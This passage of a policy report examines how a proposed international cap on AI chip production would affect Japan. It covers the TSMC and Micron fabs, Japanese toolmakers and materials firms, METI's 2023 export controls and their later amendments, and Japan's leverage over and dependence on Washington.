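For Japan's security, a fab's location matters more than who owns it. Under METI's 2024 approval, the second fab's customers will be mainly Japanese, and TSMC will consult in good faith if Tokyo asks it to supply them with more chips in a shortage. TSMC made these promises when it planned to make 6- and 12-nanometre chips there, and the AI companies that want 3-nanometre chips are mostly American. Still, in a Taiwan crisis, TSMC's customers could move production to Kumamoto with far less work than switching to Rapidus would take, because the fab will use a process they already design for.

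A cap would also hurt Kumamoto's local economy. In figures published by METI, the Kyushu Financial Group estimated in September 2024 that chips and related electronics would bring the prefecture ¥11.2 trillion in economic activity over ten years. That estimate assumed the older, larger plan for the second fab and included Sony and Mitsubishi Electric, so only part of it is at risk. In a separate estimate from August 2023, the group expected the prefecture's electronics industry to add 10,700 jobs over ten years. *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion* (Wang, 2026) found that chip output in the wider Kyushu region has risen by 60%, but local firms have won a limited share of the spending.

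### Micron's memory plant in Hiroshima

Micron has made advanced DRAM in Hiroshima for years, including the generation it stacks into the HBM for recent Nvidia accelerators. A freeze would therefore leave the plant with a meaningful production allowance but block its expansion. *Micron breaks ground on Hiroshima expansion to boost AI memory chip production* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Micron began a ¥1.5 trillion project there in July 2026, aimed mainly at HBM. METI will contribute up to ¥536 billion, including research money, according to *마이크론, 日 히로시마에 14조 투자…차세대 D램·HBM 생산기지 구축* (권, 2026).

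An early freeze on capacity would take effect before Micron starts equipping its new Hiroshima building. Micron will start moving machines into it in the second half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with METI's plan for first shipments between June and August 2028, unless the shipments come from the existing lines.

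MIRI's draft covers HBM, so any cap based on it would require inspectors to monitor Micron's Hiroshima plant. If an accelerator uses 96 memory dies, in eight stacks of twelve, and a wafer yields 288 good dies, each wafer provides enough memory for three accelerators. A line running 40,000 wafers a month could then supply about 1.4 million accelerators a year if it made only HBM. The real number would be lower because Micron also makes other memory at Hiroshima.

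Micron could adapt to a limit on accelerators more easily than Rapidus or TSMC's second fab could. HBM and ordinary DRAM begin on similar wafers, so Micron could move much of its production back to memory for phones and computers. HBM needs roughly three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, so the switch would increase the supply of memory. Prices would probably fall, and HBM, the most profitable part of Micron's business, would shrink.

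Most of that lost profit would be American, and Washington would probably speak for Micron in a negotiation. Japan itself would lose jobs, tax revenue, the value of its subsidy and orders for local suppliers. It would also lose some security of supply, since the other two HBM producers are Korean.

### The suppliers behind every fab

Japan has more at stake in its equipment and materials companies, which seldom come up in debates about Rapidus. They sell to TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Micron and Chinese chipmakers, so a worldwide cap would affect them wherever it stopped a chip factory from expanding. The table gives their sales for the financial year to March 2025, except for Lasertec (year to June 2025) and Sumco and Tokyo Ohka (2024). Demand for AI chips has risen a good deal since then.

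| Company | What it sells to chipmakers | Position in the market | Annual sales (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | Machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it; etching and film-making machines | About 90% of coating and developing machines, and nearly all of those used with EUV | 2,430 |
| Screen | Wafer-cleaning machines | World leader | 625 |
| Advantest | Machines that test finished chips | More than half of the market | 780 |
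| Disco | Saws and grinders for wafers, and their blades | Roughly 70–80% | 393 |
| Lasertec | Machines that inspect EUV masks, the plates carrying the circuit pattern | Only supplier of pattern inspection using EUV light | 251 |
| Shin-Etsu Chemical | Silicon wafers and photoresist | Largest wafer maker | 2,560 for the whole group, over a third from electronics |
| Sumco | Silicon wafers | Second-largest wafer maker | 397 |
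| Tokyo Ohka | Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating | Among the leaders | 201 |
| JSR | Photoresist | Among the leaders | Not listed since 2024 |

Shin-Etsu and Sumco together make about half of the world's silicon wafers, and Japanese firms make around 90% of its photoresist. In 2024 the government-backed Japan Investment Corporation bought JSR, a photoresist maker, for about ¥900 billion, more than three times what the state has so far paid for its shares in Rapidus.

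Companies rarely disclose how much of their revenue depends on AI. Advantest is probably the most exposed, because accelerators are large, complicated chips that take a long time to test. It forecast sales of more than ¥1 trillion for the year to March 2026, mainly because of AI. Disco benefits from HBM because manufacturers must grind memory wafers very thin before stacking the dies. Tokyo Electron and the wafer makers sell to nearly every kind of chip factory and depend less on any one product.

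Market forecasts give a rough upper limit for AI's share of the chip market. METI's February 2026 slides, using data from the consultancy Yole, put data centres at 31% of a ¥107 trillion chip market in 2025 and 39% of a ¥189 trillion market in 2035. Data centres would account for about ¥40 trillion of the ¥82 trillion in growth. The category includes ordinary servers, so the share for AI chips is smaller, but the market forecast now looks low. JEITA wrote in May 2026 that the world market would probably reach $1 trillion that year, four years earlier than expected.

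On these figures, even a total ban on AI accelerators would leave Japan's suppliers with most of their market but perhaps only half of its growth.

### Why a freeze hurts toolmakers most

Chipmakers buy equipment mainly when they expand and materials for as long as they operate. This difference largely determines who in Japan would pay for a freeze. Let K be the world's capacity for the chips a cap covers, g the rate at which it grows each year, and d the fraction of machines that chipmakers replace each year. Yearly equipment purchases E and materials purchases M are then roughly

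$$E = a(g + d)K, \qquad M = bK,$$

where a is the cost of equipping one unit of capacity and b the cost of supplying it with materials for a year. A freeze on capacity sets g to zero. Equipment sales fall at once to a fraction d/(g + d) of their previous level, while materials sales stay where they are.

Suppose capacity has been growing by 15% a year and chipmakers replace 5% of their machines. For every 100 units of capacity at the start of the freeze, purchases would be as follows.

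| Purchases per year | At the start, no freeze | At the start, with a freeze | After five years, no freeze | After five years, with a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment (units of capacity) | 20 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Materials (units of capacity supplied) | 100 | 100 | 201 | 100 |

Toolmakers lose three quarters of these sales immediately. Materials firms lose nothing at first, but after five years they sell half what they would have sold without the freeze.

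The drop in equipment sales depends on how many machines chipmakers would still replace. If they replaced 10% instead of 5%, sales would fall by 60%. The share could be that high if the treaty let TSMC and Samsung convert old lines to new nodes, and lower if the treaty banned new nodes. Toolmakers also earn revenue from repairs and spare parts, which account for more than a fifth of Tokyo Electron's sales, and Disco sells blades to replace those its customers wear out. This revenue behaves more like sales of materials.

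The five equipment companies in the table sold about ¥4.5 trillion in total. If a third of that came from capacity covered by the freeze, a 75% fall would cut their revenue by about ¥1.1 trillion a year. In less than three years, they would lose more than the state has committed to Rapidus. The loss in profit would differ from the loss in sales, and the one-third share is a guess, but even half that amount would be a serious loss for companies that were expecting growth. SEMI, the industry's trade association, forecast in December 2025 that world equipment sales would rise from $133 billion in 2025 to $156 billion in 2027.

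Materials firms would not be entirely safe either. Sumco is spending ¥225 billion, up to ¥75 billion of it from METI, on wafer plants in Saga Prefecture that are due to begin supplying customers in October 2029. It would struggle to find enough orders for those plants if chipmakers stopped expanding. A cap below present output would hurt materials firms immediately. If the world made only enough AI chips to replace old ones, output would fall to about a third, and demand for the wafers and photoresist used to make them would fall by roughly the same proportion.

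The Japanese government might therefore care more about the rules for equipment than about the total number of chips. Under the equipment clause in MIRI's draft, a Japanese toolmaker could lose an order even when the buyer was within its limit. The government could reasonably ask for automatic approval of replacement machines and spare parts.

### What Tokyo could trade

These firms also give Japan a strong bargaining position. An EUV machine is of little use without equipment to coat and develop the wafers, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all of that equipment. If Japan stayed outside a cap, its firms could keep equipping factories that the members wanted to stop. Negotiators would therefore need Japan's cooperation, even though Rapidus is absent from the market.

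Materials offer influence over the fabs a country already has, whereas refusing to sell machines mainly prevents it from building new ones. Fabs need fresh photoresist, which keeps for only months, so a country that broke the agreement could not stockpile enough to run for long. If Japan's photoresist makers stopped supplying it, production could suffer much sooner than under a ban on new machines. This method is crude, however, because it would also stop production of the chips the agreement permits.

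This influence has limits. ASML could block most new advanced capacity by itself, and American firms make other tools that every leading fab needs, so the United States and the Netherlands could enforce much of a cap through equipment alone. Threats to cut off supply also encourage customers to find other suppliers. After Japan tightened export rules in 2019 for photoresist and two other chipmaking materials going to South Korea, Korean chipmakers kept producing and their government funded domestic substitutes. China has even more reason to fund its own.

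Using this influence could also cost Japan money. Every order Tokyo blocked would be a lost sale for a Japanese company, while the whole world would share the benefit of a working cap. Japan's bargaining position is strongest before it signs, when other governments still need its agreement.

In return for signing, Tokyo could ask for a seat on the agreement's council and production rights. Rights covering Rapidus's planned 25,000 wafers a month and Kumamoto's 15,000 would total 40,000, about 11% of the world's output of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers at the end of 2025. Other governments would probably find that too much, especially if the cap was meant to be tight. Rights for Kumamoto alone would be about 4%.

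Japanese companies would want different things from the negotiation. Rapidus needs part of the cap reserved for newcomers, but that would do little for Tokyo Electron if its other customers had stopped expanding. Toolmakers would prefer a cap on accelerators alone, so that they could keep selling to factories that make other chips. Wafer and photoresist makers would be hurt less by a freeze on capacity than by a deep cut in output. METI is responsible for all of these companies and would have to decide whose losses mattered most. Its public commitments favour Rapidus, but existing sales are larger in equipment and materials.

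## The 2023 equipment export controls: how they were agreed and what they restrict

Japan has already restricted its toolmakers' sales once for security reasons. Since July 2023, Japanese firms have needed a licence to export 23 kinds of advanced chipmaking equipment, much of which a production cap would also have to cover. These licences are the closest thing to a cap in Japan's chip policy, though they don't limit how many machines Japan may sell.

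### From Washington's rules to METI's ordinance

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department released a rule restricting China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which later revised the equipment rules. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research then needed a licence to supply China's most advanced fabs.

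Japanese and Dutch companies could still sell chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs after the United States restricted its own toolmakers. Tokyo Electron's etching and film-making machines do much the same work as American ones, and ASML and Nikon make advanced lithography machines that no American company offers. If these firms had kept selling, the American rule might have greatly reduced American toolmakers' sales without stopping Chinese fabs from advancing. Washington therefore asked Japan and the Netherlands to take similar steps, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023).

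In late January 2023, officials from the three governments met in Washington and reached an understanding on tighter controls, which they never published. Outsiders therefore don't know exactly what Japan promised or whether it received anything in return, and have to infer this from the rules that followed. The governments probably kept the understanding secret for diplomatic reasons, since publishing it would have made it hard for Tokyo to say that its controls were not aimed at China. *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023), by the accounting firm Deloitte, notes that the rules name no country but followed talks among the three governments on further restricting exports to China.

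METI published its draft on 31 March 2023, a few weeks after the Dutch government announced its own plans. The ministry took public comments until 29 April, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. It issued the final ordinance on 23 May and brought it into force on 23 July, about six months after the meeting in Washington.

### The 23 items by process step

The table follows the grouping in METI's outline of the ordinance. Its descriptions simplify those in *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023) by CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls.

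| Process step | Items | Equipment that needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that remove impurities in a vacuum, remove them before the next step, or treat the wafer's surface and then clean and dry it |
| Deposition (laying down films) | 11 | Machines for films of cobalt, tungsten, molybdenum or ruthenium; for insulating films in narrow gaps; for growing silicon crystal; for films that resist etching; and for coating EUV masks |
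| Heat treatment | 1 | Machines that heat metal films to remove gaps inside them |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion lithography machines; machines that coat and develop wafers for EUV; protective covers for EUV masks; and machines that make those covers |
| Etching | 3 | Machines for the newest three-dimensional transistors, using gases or liquid chemicals, and machines that cut very deep, narrow holes |
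| Inspection | 1 | Machines that check EUV masks |

The deposition row lists certain metals because advanced chips have extremely narrow wiring. Copper conducts less well as a wire gets thinner, so manufacturers use metals such as cobalt and ruthenium for some of the smallest connections. They also have to fill the hole for each connection completely, because a tiny gap can block much of the current. Older chips have wider wiring and rarely need these deposition machines.

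Five of the 23 items are useful only with EUV lithography: the mask covers, the machines that make them, and the equipment for coating masks, inspecting masks and treating wafers. The Dutch government had never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, so restricting these items probably cost Japanese firms few existing sales there. The restrictions mainly made it harder for China to assemble the supporting equipment for its own EUV line.

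The count of 23 items is a poor measure of the list's breadth, because one deposition item covers ten types of machine. CISTEC calculated that this item covered at least 95% of the deposition equipment on the American list of October 2022. The other ten deposition items on Japan's list were not in that American entry, so Japan's list of deposition equipment was longer than the American one it was said to have copied.

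### Three technical thresholds

METI's ordinance defines the controlled equipment by what each machine can do and doesn't mention chip nodes. A machine above the threshold needs a licence even if the buyer wants it for older chips. News coverage, including Clarke's *Japan adds to chipmaking equipment export restrictions*, often described the controls as covering equipment for chips below 14 nanometres.

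The lithography threshold uses a standard formula for the finest pattern that a machine can print. The width of the narrowest line depends on the wavelength of the light, λ, and on the numerical aperture, NA, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. METI requires a licence if

$$\frac{0.25 \times \lambda}{NA} \leq 45,$$

with λ in nanometres and at least 193. The factor 0.25 is the theoretical limit for a single exposure. An older item on Japan's list uses the same formula with a factor of 0.35, as METI's current text shows, and the difference decides which machines need a licence.

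| Machine using 193-nanometre light | Typical best NA | Result with 0.35 (older item) | Result with 0.25 (2023 item) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, with air between lens and wafer | 0.93 | 72.6 | 51.9 |
| Immersion, with water between lens and wafer | 1.35 | 50.0 | 35.7 |

Under the older factor, even the best immersion machines fell just outside the limit of 45 nanometres. The new factor put them within the limit but still excluded dry machines. EUV machines were already on the list because their wavelength is far below 193 nanometres.

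Immersion machines matter because a fab can use them several times on one layer, printing part of the pattern each time, and so make chips at 7 nanometres without EUV. But fabs also use them for ordinary chips at 28 and 45 nanometres, so this threshold did not separate advanced from mature production well. To address this, CISTEC suggested in its April 2023 comments to METI adding a test of overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with the one beneath it. Printing a layer in several exposures requires more accurate overlay than printing it in one.

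An etching threshold separates the newest chips from older ones much more clearly. In the newest transistors, the gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon. To make these transistors, a fab stacks alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then removes the silicon-germanium. METI lists machines that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon.

Suppose the machine has to etch 20 nanometres sideways into the stack. At a ratio of 100, it removes at most 0.2 nanometres from each exposed silicon surface. At a ratio of 10, it could remove 2 nanometres from both the top and the bottom of a sheet 5 nanometres thick, which is most of the sheet. Flat and fin-shaped transistors have no such sheets, so a fab making older chips has little reason to buy this machine. Rapidus needs the process for every 2-nanometre wafer.

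METI's third etching item mainly concerns memory chips. It covers machines that can cut a hole less than 100 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as it is wide, if they also have pulsed power and valves that switch gases in under 300 milliseconds. Flash memory makers etch holes like this through stacks of storage layers, and DRAM makers use narrower ones for the capacitors that store each bit. Tom's Hardware's *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China* predicted that the Chinese flash maker YMTC and SMIC, China's largest foundry, would lose access to equipment they needed.

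### How the licences work

Japan imposed the controls under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which lets the industry minister require a licence for exports of goods and technology that could threaten international peace and security. A cabinet order lists broad categories, including equipment for making semiconductors, and a METI ordinance sets the specifications for each. In 2023 METI changed only the specifications and the notices that explain them, so it needed no new law from the Diet.

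The controls also cover the technology for designing or making the listed machines, and the software for using them. They apply to every destination, so a Japanese toolmaker needs a licence to send a listed machine to Texas as well as to Shanghai, though the procedures for the two differ considerably.

Companies can use a bulk licence for exports to 42 countries and territories. METI grants these licences to exporters with reliable internal controls, and each one covers a range of transactions, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. METI examines each sale to the other 160 or so destinations separately.

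The favoured group is based on the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member countries have agreed since 1996 on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. METI removed Japan and Russia from the list and added Taiwan and Singapore, so the favoured group also has 42 members. It includes India and Turkey. Exports to Israel and Malaysia, which both have sizeable chip industries, need individual licences, as do exports to China.

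The controls are country-neutral, meaning they list goods and name no target country. They still treat countries differently, in a way that suits Japan's commercial interests, because most of the places where TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron make advanced chips are in the favoured group.

METI could use the same law to carry out part of a production cap. If a treaty required members to stop supplying machines to non-members, the ministry could probably write the ban into its ordinance within months. But the Act regulates exports, so Tokyo would presumably need new legislation to limit what Rapidus or TSMC made in Japan, or to restrict machine sales within the country as MIRI's draft would.

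### METI's stated reasons

Nishimura, then head of the industry ministry (METI), told reporters on 31 March 2023 that advanced chips could threaten international peace and security if armed forces used them. The controls were meant to prevent military diversion and to complement the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to CISTEC's account of the press conference. The Arrangement's members, who include Russia, decide by consensus, so a new control on chip equipment had little chance of passing after the invasion of Ukraine.

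When a reporter asked whether Japan had China in mind, Nishimura replied that the measure applied to all regions and targeted no particular country, and that Japan was neither matching nor following the American rules. He said Japan had discussed export controls with the United States, the Netherlands and other partners, but was introducing the measures that it considered necessary. The minister also spoke of Japan's "responsibility as a technological nation", in remarks that Clarke quotes from Reuters.

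The denial is only partly convincing. Japan's list differed from the American one, and its controls required licences rather than banning exports. Nishimura said that METI could still approve exports to China if it saw no risk of military use. But METI also said it had considered other countries' latest controls on chipmaking equipment, and Japan acted after an American request and a trilateral meeting. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, an English translation of the documents, cautions that the controls apply regardless of destination, despite press speculation about China. That describes the text correctly but doesn't establish why METI wrote it.

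Nishimura said companies had told METI that they expected only a limited effect. CISTEC asked for clearer definitions and for clarity on whether the controls would cover machines that customers used for both EUV and older lithography.

China's commerce ministry said the controls would seriously damage companies in both countries and disrupt global supply chains, according to Chinascope. Chinascope expected the controls to affect about ten Japanese manufacturers. China also announced licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, though Nordot described that as apparent retaliation against the United States.

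### What Japan left out

Japan's list of machines was long, but its controls did not reach as far as the American ones. US export law still applies to many products after they leave the country. A machine built abroad can need an American licence if it contains enough American parts or depends on American technology, and reselling it from one foreign country to another can also require a licence.

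METI's control applies when the equipment leaves Japan. The ministry can attach conditions to a licence, but if a factory in Singapore later sold a used Japanese etching machine to China, that sale would fall mainly under Singapore's law. Japanese firms could also build machines abroad. They would need a licence to export the designs, and could get a bulk licence for a favoured destination, but the equipment control would not cover the finished machines because they would not be leaving Japan.

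Japan has a rule for residents who arrange sales between two foreign countries. METI (2025) lists it among the regulations the ministry was amending and says it covers goods that might help someone develop nuclear or similar weapons. The rule would rarely apply to a deal for ordinary chipmaking equipment.

The October 2022 US rule also requires American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, even if no American product is involved. Japan has no equivalent. METI's outline covers knowledge for designing and making the listed machines but doesn't mention knowledge for servicing them. It seems, therefore, that a Japanese engineer working for a Chinese fab could maintain a listed machine there without a licence, though spare parts shipped from Japan would need one.

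US exporters also need permission to send almost any American equipment to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, even if the equipment is not on a control list. METI's 2023 ordinance restricts machines by their specifications, whichever factory is buying, so a Japanese toolmaker could sell the same fab a model just below the threshold. The ordinance also did not cover AI chips, which Washington had restricted in October 2022.

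These omissions would matter if Japan joined a production cap, because a country outside the agreement could acquire used Japanese equipment from owners in third countries. To prevent this, Japan would have to control the resale of its equipment abroad, as the United States does, or the other members would have to police it.

### Amendments from 2024 to 2026

METI has changed the controls repeatedly since 2023. The dates in the table are when each amendment took effect.

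| Date | What METI added or changed |
|---|---|
| 8 September 2024 | Technology for transistors with the gate all the way round; electron microscopes for copying chip designs; chips that work near absolute zero; quantum computers; revised thresholds for seven of the 23 items |
| 28 May 2025 | AI chips and computers containing them; more etching, deposition, heating, cleaning and inspection machines; imprint lithography; upgrade kits for immersion machines; EUV masks; chip design software |
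| 9 October 2025 | Wider checks on buyers of goods outside the main list, and measures against diversion through trusted countries |
| 14 February 2026 | Modules and other assemblies containing chips that users can reprogram after manufacture |

The 2024 amendment relaxed an important restriction on immersion lithography machines by limiting it to those with an overlay error of 2.4 nanometres or less, which freed some older models. METI said it wanted a level playing field, so it was presumably worried that Japanese firms needed licences for machines their foreign competitors could sell more freely. CISTEC had requested roughly this change 15 months before METI published the amendment.

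The new limit created a loophole, because a Chinese fab could buy a less accurate machine and improve it later. In 2025 METI added controls on kits that bring an immersion machine within the limits and also raise its hourly output by at least 1%. It also tightened one of its controls on etching machines, which had covered only those with gas valves faster than 300 milliseconds and at least 20 separately controlled temperature zones. The new thresholds are 500 milliseconds and ten zones.

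The gate-all-around entry also applies to Rapidus. Since September 2024, companies have needed a licence to export the technology for designing or making gate-all-around chips, including the detailed settings for each manufacturing step. METI exempted most process design kits, so Rapidus can generally give foreign designers the files they need without this licence.

METI opened the draft of the 2025 amendment for comment in January 2025. CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025) found it more specific and technically detailed than the earlier controls. Some of the details closely match American ones. Japan's item for wafer inspection covers machines that detect defects of 21 nanometres or less and have, for example, an electron beam with a resolution of 1.65 nanometres or better. CISTEC (2026) prints an American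 entry with the same figures but warns against treating the two as legally identical.

Japan's list has contained a definition of an advanced AI chip since May 2025, when METI added such chips. The definition has two parts. The chip must be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, leaving out ordinary working memory, and its total processing performance (TPP) must be at least 6,000. If a chip has several processing units, where unit i performs T trillion operations a second on numbers b bits long, then

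$$\text{TPP} = \sum_i T_i \times b_i.$$

METI's example is a chip with two units, each performing 200 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2 × 200 × 16, or 6,400, so it meets that part of the test. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

A small change in the counting rules can halve a chip's score. The 2025 text used the longest number going into or coming out of a calculation. According to METI, a revision to a notice of November 2025 counts only the numbers going into the multiplication. If the chip in the example took in 16-bit numbers and produced 32-bit results, it would score 12,800 by the first method and 6,400 by the second.

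Negotiators could use this definition for a cap on accelerators, and METI would already know how to apply it. But a chip designer could avoid meeting it by slowing the connections between chips, as Nvidia did with the H800, a version of the H100 for China. The United States dropped its own connection-speed test in October 2023, but Japan's definition still has one.

The October 2025 changes extended beyond advanced technology to ordinary chips and inspection equipment. Exporters of these goods must now check for themselves whether many of their buyers might use them for weapons. METI's list of organisations requiring extra care grew by 87, to 835, according to *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained*, a guide from a compliance software company (Hamamoto, 2026). METI can also now require an exporter to apply for a licence to ship to a trusted country if it suspects that the goods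 will go elsewhere. This narrows the re-export gap a little, but the power applies only before the goods leave Japan.

The February 2026 amendment closed another loophole in the list. Reprogrammable chips had long needed a licence when sold alone, but building one into a larger product could remove the requirement. METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Export Trade* (2025) added modules and assemblies containing these chips to the list. METI opened another package for comment on 19 October 2026. According to Hamamoto, it would change an entry for electronic test equipment, and METI had not set an effective date as of early November.

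## Whether Tokyo follows Washington: what the controls and later disputes show

Following an American request, Japan brought its equipment controls into force less than ten months after the United States did. This is the main evidence for the view that Tokyo would accept a production cap if Washington backed one. Rapidus's dependence on foreign companies strengthens this view, because if the United States and its partners could stop Rapidus from completing its fab, Japan would gain little by refusing a cap, however highly its ministers valued the company.

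### What Rapidus gets from abroad

METI planned for foreign help from the start. The second step of its strategy, according to slides it published in October 2025, is to learn next-generation chip technology through a joint project with the United States. In February 2023, Nishimura, then industry minister, told reporters that the investment was too large for any single country (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)*, 2023).

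The table shows what Rapidus would lose if each group of foreign suppliers or customers withdrew. The last column is an estimate because Rapidus has not published its contracts.

| What Rapidus needs | Where it comes from | Likely effect of a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, Netherlands | Machines already in the fab run until they need parts or servicing, and expansion stops |
| 2-nanometre process | IBM, United States | Engineers keep what they learned in Albany but lose IBM's help with unsolved problems, and possibly the licence |
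| Research for 1.4 nanometres | imec, Belgium | The next generation comes late or not at all |
| Chip design software | Mostly American firms such as Synopsys | Customers cannot finish designs for the process |
| HBM | South Korea and the American firm Micron | No complete AI accelerators |
| Orders for AI chips | Mostly American designers | The fab has to rely on Japanese customers such as Fujitsu |

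Washington could probably stop the supply of the Dutch machines by itself. ASML makes them under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and its subsidiary Cymer builds their light source in San Diego, Dylan writes in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. The essay is based on interviews with former American and Dutch officials.

This changes the earlier calculation of what Japan would lose under a cap. That calculation compared accepting a cap with building freely, but a country that refused might not be able to build freely. Let q be the chance that Rapidus would work if the coalition withheld its machines and technology, and R the value of anything else Japan would lose by staying outside. Refusing would then make sense only if

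$$qV > F + R,$$

where V is again the value of a working Rapidus and F the further public money it needs. When Rapidus can buy what it needs and has a one-in-three chance, F is about ¥1.07 trillion and V has to exceed ¥3.2 trillion. Suppose instead that q is one in 20. F rises to about ¥1.22 trillion, because the state would be more likely to have to repay the loans it guarantees, and even with R at zero V would have to exceed about ¥24 trillion. Few officials could defend a figure that high. So if the threat is credible, it hardly matters whether Tokyo or the sceptics are right about Rapidus.

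### MIRI's case for a coalition without everyone

The threat would be credible only if a coalition could control the supply of chips without every country joining. In an essay on countries that stay outside its proposed agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that this is possible. Outsiders would need advanced chips to train dangerous AI, and even China has made slow progress in copying the few companies that can make them. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, the team thinks it would be virtually impossible for any other country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Chips that outsiders already owned would wear out or become obsolete.

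To attract members, the team would also let them use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes and help poorer countries pay for monitoring. Countries outside the coalition would face import bans on their AI services and restrictions on chipmaking materials. If one of them moved towards superintelligence, the coalition could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware.

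All this is more persuasive for a country with no chip industry than for Japan. The essay lists Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not Japan, as important members because they control crucial links in the supply chain. Yet a coalition that excluded Japan would stop Rapidus at the risk of losing the Japanese coating machines and photoresist needed to make the chips it permits.

Japan would find that leverage hard to use. Dylan suggests that a middle-sized power must meet three conditions before its hold over a supply chain gives it influence: the stronger country must have no easy substitute, it must lose more than the middle power from a cutoff, and the middle power must be able to withstand the stronger country's response. Japan probably meets the first condition in coating machines and photoresist. It would struggle with the other two, because its companies would lose their best customers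 and Washington could respond with tariffs or by withholding chips. Japan also relies on the United States for its defence, and The Star's *China's pressure campaign tests Trump's commitment to Japan* (2026) reports that analysts think Washington has held back its support against Chinese pressure.

Japan's leverage is therefore more useful for getting better terms inside a coalition than for staying out of one. But the whole argument assumes that Washington wants a cap. Japan's dependence on the United States might push it to join an American-backed cap, but if Washington doesn't want one, that dependence would lead Japan to refuse a cap led by anyone else.

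### Three readings of the 2023 controls

Japan's dependence means that Washington could press it hard. The best evidence of whether Tokyo would give way is what it did in 2023, which analysts explain in different ways.

One explanation is that Japan gave way to pressure. Wang Wan of Peking University writes in *美国对华发动“芯片战”与日本政企背离倾向* (2023) that Washington required Japan and other allies to follow its controls. Wang expected Japanese equipment and materials companies to suffer huge losses as a result. This would mean that Tokyo put the alliance ahead of its own industry and would presumably do so again.

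Japan may also have joined the controls because it already agreed with their aim. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *Biden enlists Japan & Netherlands to fight US-China chips war* that the Japanese and Dutch governments both saw China as a security threat and wanted to limit its access to advanced technology. He added that the United States could threaten to withhold components that their toolmakers needed, but doubted that Biden's officials had made an explicit threat. Nishimura's public account is also consistent with this explanation. Two weeks after the reported agreement in Washington, the minister said that Japan had made no decision and would apply its own export law while staying in close contact with like-minded countries.

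American supporters of tougher rules tend to think Japan did too little. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a statement from a Washington advocacy group, describes an "allied gap" between American controls and those of Japan and the Netherlands. If Tokyo left that gap deliberately, it did enough to avoid a quarrel with Washington while protecting Japanese companies' remaining sales. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* is more favorable, describing significant and often discreet steps that Japan and the Netherlands took, partly because of American pressure, while trying to limit Chinese retaliation.

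These explanations overlap, and officials in different ministries may have had different motives. But the explanations lead to different predictions about a cap, and no Japanese official has confirmed any of those predictions.

| Why Japan acted in 2023 | If Washington backed a cap | If Washington opposed a cap | What Tokyo would bargain for |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gave way to pressure | It would sign, even at a high cost to Rapidus | It would refuse | Relief from American penalties |
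| It shared the security aim | It would sign if its own officials thought unlimited AI chips were dangerous | It might still argue for one | Control over definitions and licences |
| It gave the minimum | It would sign a weak version and delay the rest | It would refuse | Exemptions for present sales and planned fabs |

### Equipment sales to China after July 2023

Japanese toolmakers' sales to China rose in 2023, which suggests that Japan did not make a large sacrifice by adopting the controls. China was already the largest foreign market for Japanese chipmaking equipment in fiscal 2021, with 33% of sales, according to a reporter who questioned Nishimura. At Tokyo Electron, China's share rose from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to more than 40% in the following year, and the controls were in force for most of that second year.

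The first annual decline came in the year to March 2026. Combined sales to China by Tokyo Electron, Advantest, Screen, Disco and Kokusai Electric fell by 10%, according to Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia. Nikkei attributed the decline to Beijing's promotion of its own toolmakers. Chinese experts quoted by Global Times, a state-owned newspaper, blamed Japan's controls for speeding up that effort. Both explanations may be right, since a Chinese fab that fears losing its Japanese supplier has more reason to try a domestic one.

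Wang's forecast of huge losses was therefore wrong, at least for the first few years, and the companies that told METI to expect a limited effect were right. This does not show that Tokyo protected its exporters, because Chinese demand would have lifted Japanese sales however strictly METI handled its licences. Chinese fabs were buying large amounts of equipment for older kinds of chip and stocking up in case of further restrictions, so American toolmakers also came to depend more on China in 2023 and 2024, despite facing stricter rules. The number of licences METI refused would be better evidence, but no such figures seem to be public.

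The sales show that the controls cost little, so Tokyo's agreement to them shows only that it would accept a small commercial loss when Washington asked. A freeze could cost the toolmakers far more, about ¥1.1 trillion a year by the earlier estimate, and nothing in 2023 tested whether Tokyo would accept a loss of that size.

### The Dutch case

The Netherlands faced the same American request, and more is known about its response. Most of the former officials Dylan interviewed thought the Dutch would not have restricted immersion lithography machines on the same timetable without American pressure. One former US official said the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to".

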